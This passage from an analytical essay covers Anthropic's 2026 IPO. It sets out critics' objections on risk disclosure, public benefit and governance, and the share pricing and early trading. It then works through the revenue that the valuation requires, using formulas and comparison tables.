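Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and would wait for the whole industry to do so. That conclusion is now partly out of date, because on November 30 Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. But Anthropic gives up much less in a six-week delay than it would in the kind of pause he had in mind, so the delay is only weak evidence against his conclusion.

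Five days before that announcement, the British journalist Matthew d'Ancona (2026) argued in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that the IPO and the speed of the technology were bringing the catastrophe closer. The sale gave Anthropic more money for computing, but the company already had more than $130 billion, so the danger he describes depends more on the race between AI companies than on the share sale.

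### Who bears the losses and who shares the gains

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus counts harm to other people only when it might cost Anthropic money. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks. Its examples include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing material.

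He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would explain, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He says the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. This matters to shareholders too, because a customer who skips the checking seems to save money until something goes wrong.

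Some of Chakravorti's examples would not belong in Anthropic's statement, because the Dutch algorithm was the tax authority's and the Kenyan workers labeled text for OpenAI. Enforcement is a bigger problem. Companies are careful in a prospectus because people who buy shares can sue over it, but people who never bought shares cannot. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report on how they have served the people they affect, and Chakravorti finds that Anthropic describes its efforts rather than the results. A second document might not be much better without a penalty for leaving things out.

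The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026), in which Elizabeth Wilkins asked four policy experts which single change would do most to make Anthropic accountable and spread the benefits. She suggested changing the company's structure or its public-benefit duties, or giving the public a stake, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

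A one-tenth stake in a company valued at $1.5 trillion would be worth $150 billion, or about $440 for each person in the United States. That would hardly compensate someone who had lost a job. But the stake would grow in value if AI companies came to earn a large part of what workers earn now, so it could serve as a kind of insurance. If the gains mostly reached people as lower prices instead, as Nordhaus found for earlier inventions, the stake would pay little, and people without wages couldn't benefit much from the lower prices.

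### Whether Anthropic should have sold shares at all

A week before the public filing, Matt Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, asked the SEC to stop the sale. In *Block the IPO* (2026), he argued that the public had strong reason to distrust Anthropic's financial information and that a huge offering would make markets even more dependent on AI.

The later filings allow a partial test of his suspicion. In mid-October, Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. The November amendment gave revenue of $16.96 billion, so the first figure was accurate. But the amendment showed an official loss of about 3 percent of revenue instead of the adjusted profit, probably in large part because of the $2 billion in donation-matching charges. Anyone who relied on the early margin would have been too optimistic, though the correction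 came before the shares went on sale.

Lepore and Kedrosky both object to the limits on share buyers' control, for nearly opposite reasons. Lepore dislikes the idea of seven founders deciding what counts as a benefit to humanity. Kedrosky worries that shareholders who want a change can't force one. Giving shareholders more power would address Kedrosky's concern but might make Lepore's worse, since many shareholders would care more about profit than the founders do. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is much of a safeguard. He thinks that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

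New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office helps invest the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to pause the offering for a different reason. Scherer reports that Levine cited the company's own statements that AI might be advancing faster than society can understand or control it. If Anthropic believed this, Levine's request was reasonable. But pausing the offering would not have paused the research, which Anthropic could already pay for. A pause would also have let the company keep its accounts and computing contracts private for longer.

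## What investors paid for the shares

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.49 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and over the summer investors expected a valuation of about $2 trillion. Buyers had more than three weeks to read the prospectus, so the price gives some indication of how much of the company's vision they accepted.

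### The valuation before the sale

In August, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic could seek a valuation of "at least $2 trillion" (cited in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, 2026). On October 15, Reuters reported that people at an investor meeting had discussed about $1.5 trillion, and that some were disappointed by slowing growth. When the prospectus became public eleven days later, investors expected $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times (*AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing*, 2026).

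Revenue had grown by nearly half in three months, but investors were disappointed because it had grown by 144 percent in the three months before. Another quarter of 144 percent growth would have brought in $28 billion instead of $17 billion. Investors were paying mostly for revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn, so slower growth reduced the valuation by much more than the $11 billion difference.

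AI shares then fell, and by November 18 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology, had lost 13 percent since early October (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, linked the uncertainty to a change of leadership at the chipmaker Nvidia and a public backlash against data centers. Anthropic marketed its shares at $70 to $78, which valued the company at roughly $1.26 trillion to $1.40 trillion. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, and Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares.

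Investors paid about a quarter less than the expected price because of one company's quarterly sales and stock market sentiment. These reasons have little to do with whether AI will change the economy more than electricity did.

| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of Anthropic ($ trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 28 | Private funding round | 0.965 |
| August | Reported target | At least 2 |
| October 15 | Investor meeting | About 1.5 |
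| October 26 | Investors' expectations | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| November 18 | Offer price, $83 | 1.49 |
| November 19 | Opening price, $111.50 | 2.00 |
| November 19 | Close, $97.17 | 1.74 |
| November 24 | Close, $81.91 | 1.47 |
| November 30 | Close, $106.45 | 1.91 |
| December 3 | Close, about $121 | 2.17 |

The values from November 18 onward are fully diluted, meaning they also count shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. Many news reports count only existing shares. On the morning of December 3, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) valued the company at $1.57 trillion, at $118.86 a share, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion, at $122.14 a share. The first valuation implies about 13.2 billion shares and the second about 18 billion. The larger count is better for judging the price,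 because the additional shares will also have a claim on future profits.

### The offering and the first two weeks of trading

Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares, worth $81.3 billion at $83 each. The seven co-founders sold 23.6 million of those shares, so the company's own shares brought in $79.4 billion, and some reports give that figure instead. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion. SpaceX, the previous record holder, had raised $75 billion in June, or about $86 billion with its banks' additional shares.

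Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Most of them make chips, and Google and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic, so these investors gain from Anthropic's spending even if the shares do badly.

Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). CNBC's sources called demand from these investors the largest for any IPO, as *Anthropic’s record IPO* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) reported.

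The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price (AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026)). Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13 percent by the close. The whole sector did worse the next day, when Nvidia fell 14 percent, bringing its loss since October 6 to 47.5 percent (Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026)).

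Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on November 24, closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). The sell-off doesn't fully explain the fall, because other AI shares had rallied the day before and Anthropic's had not. Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) lists other concerns, including cheaper open-weight models and sales by insiders. It also notes that Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on their second day of trading in 2012, and that an early drop doesn't necessarily predict longer-term performance.

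The shares recovered as quickly as they had fallen. After touching $73.85 later that week, they closed at $106.45 on November 30, up 15.9 percent that day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Amodei announced the training delay the same day, but the rebound had begun two sessions earlier. On December 3 the shares rose another 8.3 percent to a record close (每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026)), which works out to about $121.

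Other AI companies did not share in the rise in Anthropic's stock. On December 4 the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4 percent as investors questioned whether AI could produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centers (AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026)). One cause was OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). Anthropic's revenue had already reached a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Its shares may have risen partly because investors expected it to take business from OpenAI, which they could expect without believing that AI would change the economy more than they had previously thought.

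### How much revenue the price requires

The method that Bernstein and Cummings used to work backward from a share price fits into one formula:

revenue needed in ten years = V(1 + r)^10 / (P × m)

V is the company's value today, and r is the yearly return buyers want. P is the company's price-to-earnings ratio in ten years (its value divided by its yearly profit), and m is the share of revenue it keeps as profit after tax.

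At the offer price, V is $1.49 trillion. If buyers want a return of 10 percent a year, the company has to be worth $3.86 trillion in 2036. At 25 times earnings, it needs a yearly profit of $155 billion and, at a 25 percent margin, revenue of about $618 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in 2036 ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 618 |
| Return of 7% a year | 469 |
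| Return of 15% a year | 964 |
| 15 times earnings | 1,031 |
| 35 times earnings | 442 |
| Profit margin of 10% | 1,546 |
| Profit margin of 40% | 386 |
| Bought at about $121 a share | 901 |

The margin matters most and is one of the hardest inputs to predict. If competition keeps Anthropic's margin at 10 percent, the company needs more revenue than Damodaran assumed in his best case. The formula also assumes that the number of shares stays the same. If Anthropic issues 2 percent more shares each year to pay employees or buy computing, the $618 billion rises to about $750 billion.

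Even $618 billion is three times the $207 billion a year that would cover the computing commitments. To reach $618 billion from $68 billion, revenue has to grow by about 25 percent a year for ten years. Amazon's revenue grew by 24 percent a year from a similar starting point, from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022. But Anthropic is growing much faster now than Amazon was then. If it meets its own forecast for 2028, growth of about 15 percent a year after that would be enough to reach $618 billion.

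On October 29, Cape Fear Advisors published a similar calculation in the other direction, working out the buyer's return from revenue and an assumed price of $2 trillion. Its slow and fast cases start with its two estimates of revenue over the next year, about $82 billion and $193 billion. In both cases, revenue then grows as fast as it did at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in its best ten years after reaching a similar size. Investors end up paying as much for each dollar of revenue as they paid for Alphabet or Meta in October.

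The first column of returns is Cape Fear's. The others apply its method to the prices that buyers actually paid.

| Revenue over the next year | Yearly return at $2 trillion | At the offer price | At the December 3 close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $82 billion | 2.2–4.5% | 5.3–7.6% | 1.4–3.6% |
| $193 billion | 11.4–13.9% | 14.7–17.3% | 10.5–13.0% |

A ten-year US government bond paid 5.02 percent on December 4. In the slow case, buyers at $83 would do slightly better than the bond and buyers at $121 would do worse, despite taking far more risk. Even the slow case is fairly generous after the first year, because it has Anthropic match the best decade of one of the most successful companies in history.

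Cape Fear also estimated how much of a $1.5 trillion price for Anthropic was for growth that had not happened yet. It valued the company's current revenue at Alphabet's and Meta's multiples and attributed the remaining 62 to 69 percent of the price to future growth. The same method gives 56 to 65 percent for Facebook in 2012 and at most 19 percent for Google in 2004.

### Why the price is weak evidence for the vision

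An exceptional company doesn't need a transformed economy. Walmart and Amazon each take in more than $618 billion a year already.

How much AI would have to change the economy for Anthropic to reach $618 billion depends on what AI companies can charge. If Anthropic earns 20 cents for each dollar that people would be paid for the same work, Claude would have to do $3.1 trillion of work, or about 8 percent of the more than $40 trillion that the prospectus gives as the wages of the world's knowledge workers. At 5 cents, Claude would have to do $12.4 trillion. If rivals did three times as much work as Claude at the same price, the total would be about $49 trillion, which is more than all those wages. So a buyer who expects low prices and a market shared by several companies needs something like Anthropic's vision to come true, but a buyer who expects high prices doesn't.

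A price also reflects an average of what a company might be worth, weighted by how likely investors think each outcome is. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that Anthropic is worth $10 trillion and a 90 percent chance that it is worth $540 billion. They would pay about $1.49 trillion for the company, the same as investors who were sure it would be a steady, very profitable business. Investors might therefore buy the shares even if they think the vision will probably fail.

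The people who bought in November were also a small and unusually keen group. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, about 6 percent of the fully diluted total. The price shows what those buyers would pay, and they might pay less if the owners of the rest wanted to sell. People who thought the company was worth half as much mostly stayed away. Betting against a share means borrowing it first, which is harder when few are available. The orders for seven times the shares on offer also exaggerate demand, because investors in a popular IPO often ask for more than they want, knowing they will get only part of it.

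More shares will reach the market as lock-ups, which temporarily stop insiders from selling, expire. Anthropic's end in stages, some tied to its earnings announcements. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, thought these expirations and insider sales could decide whether the price holds. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, but this is little evidence of doubt because it was a small part of what they owned.

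Some investors bought the shares without judging the vision. Anthropic encouraged this a little in the prospectus by asking investors "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms". Index funds are a larger example, because a fund that copies a stock index has to buy Anthropic once the index includes it, at whatever the price is that day. Other fund managers may buy to avoid falling behind the index. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Amodei in October that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Through index funds, some of that risk would reach people saving for retirement who never chose to buy the shares.
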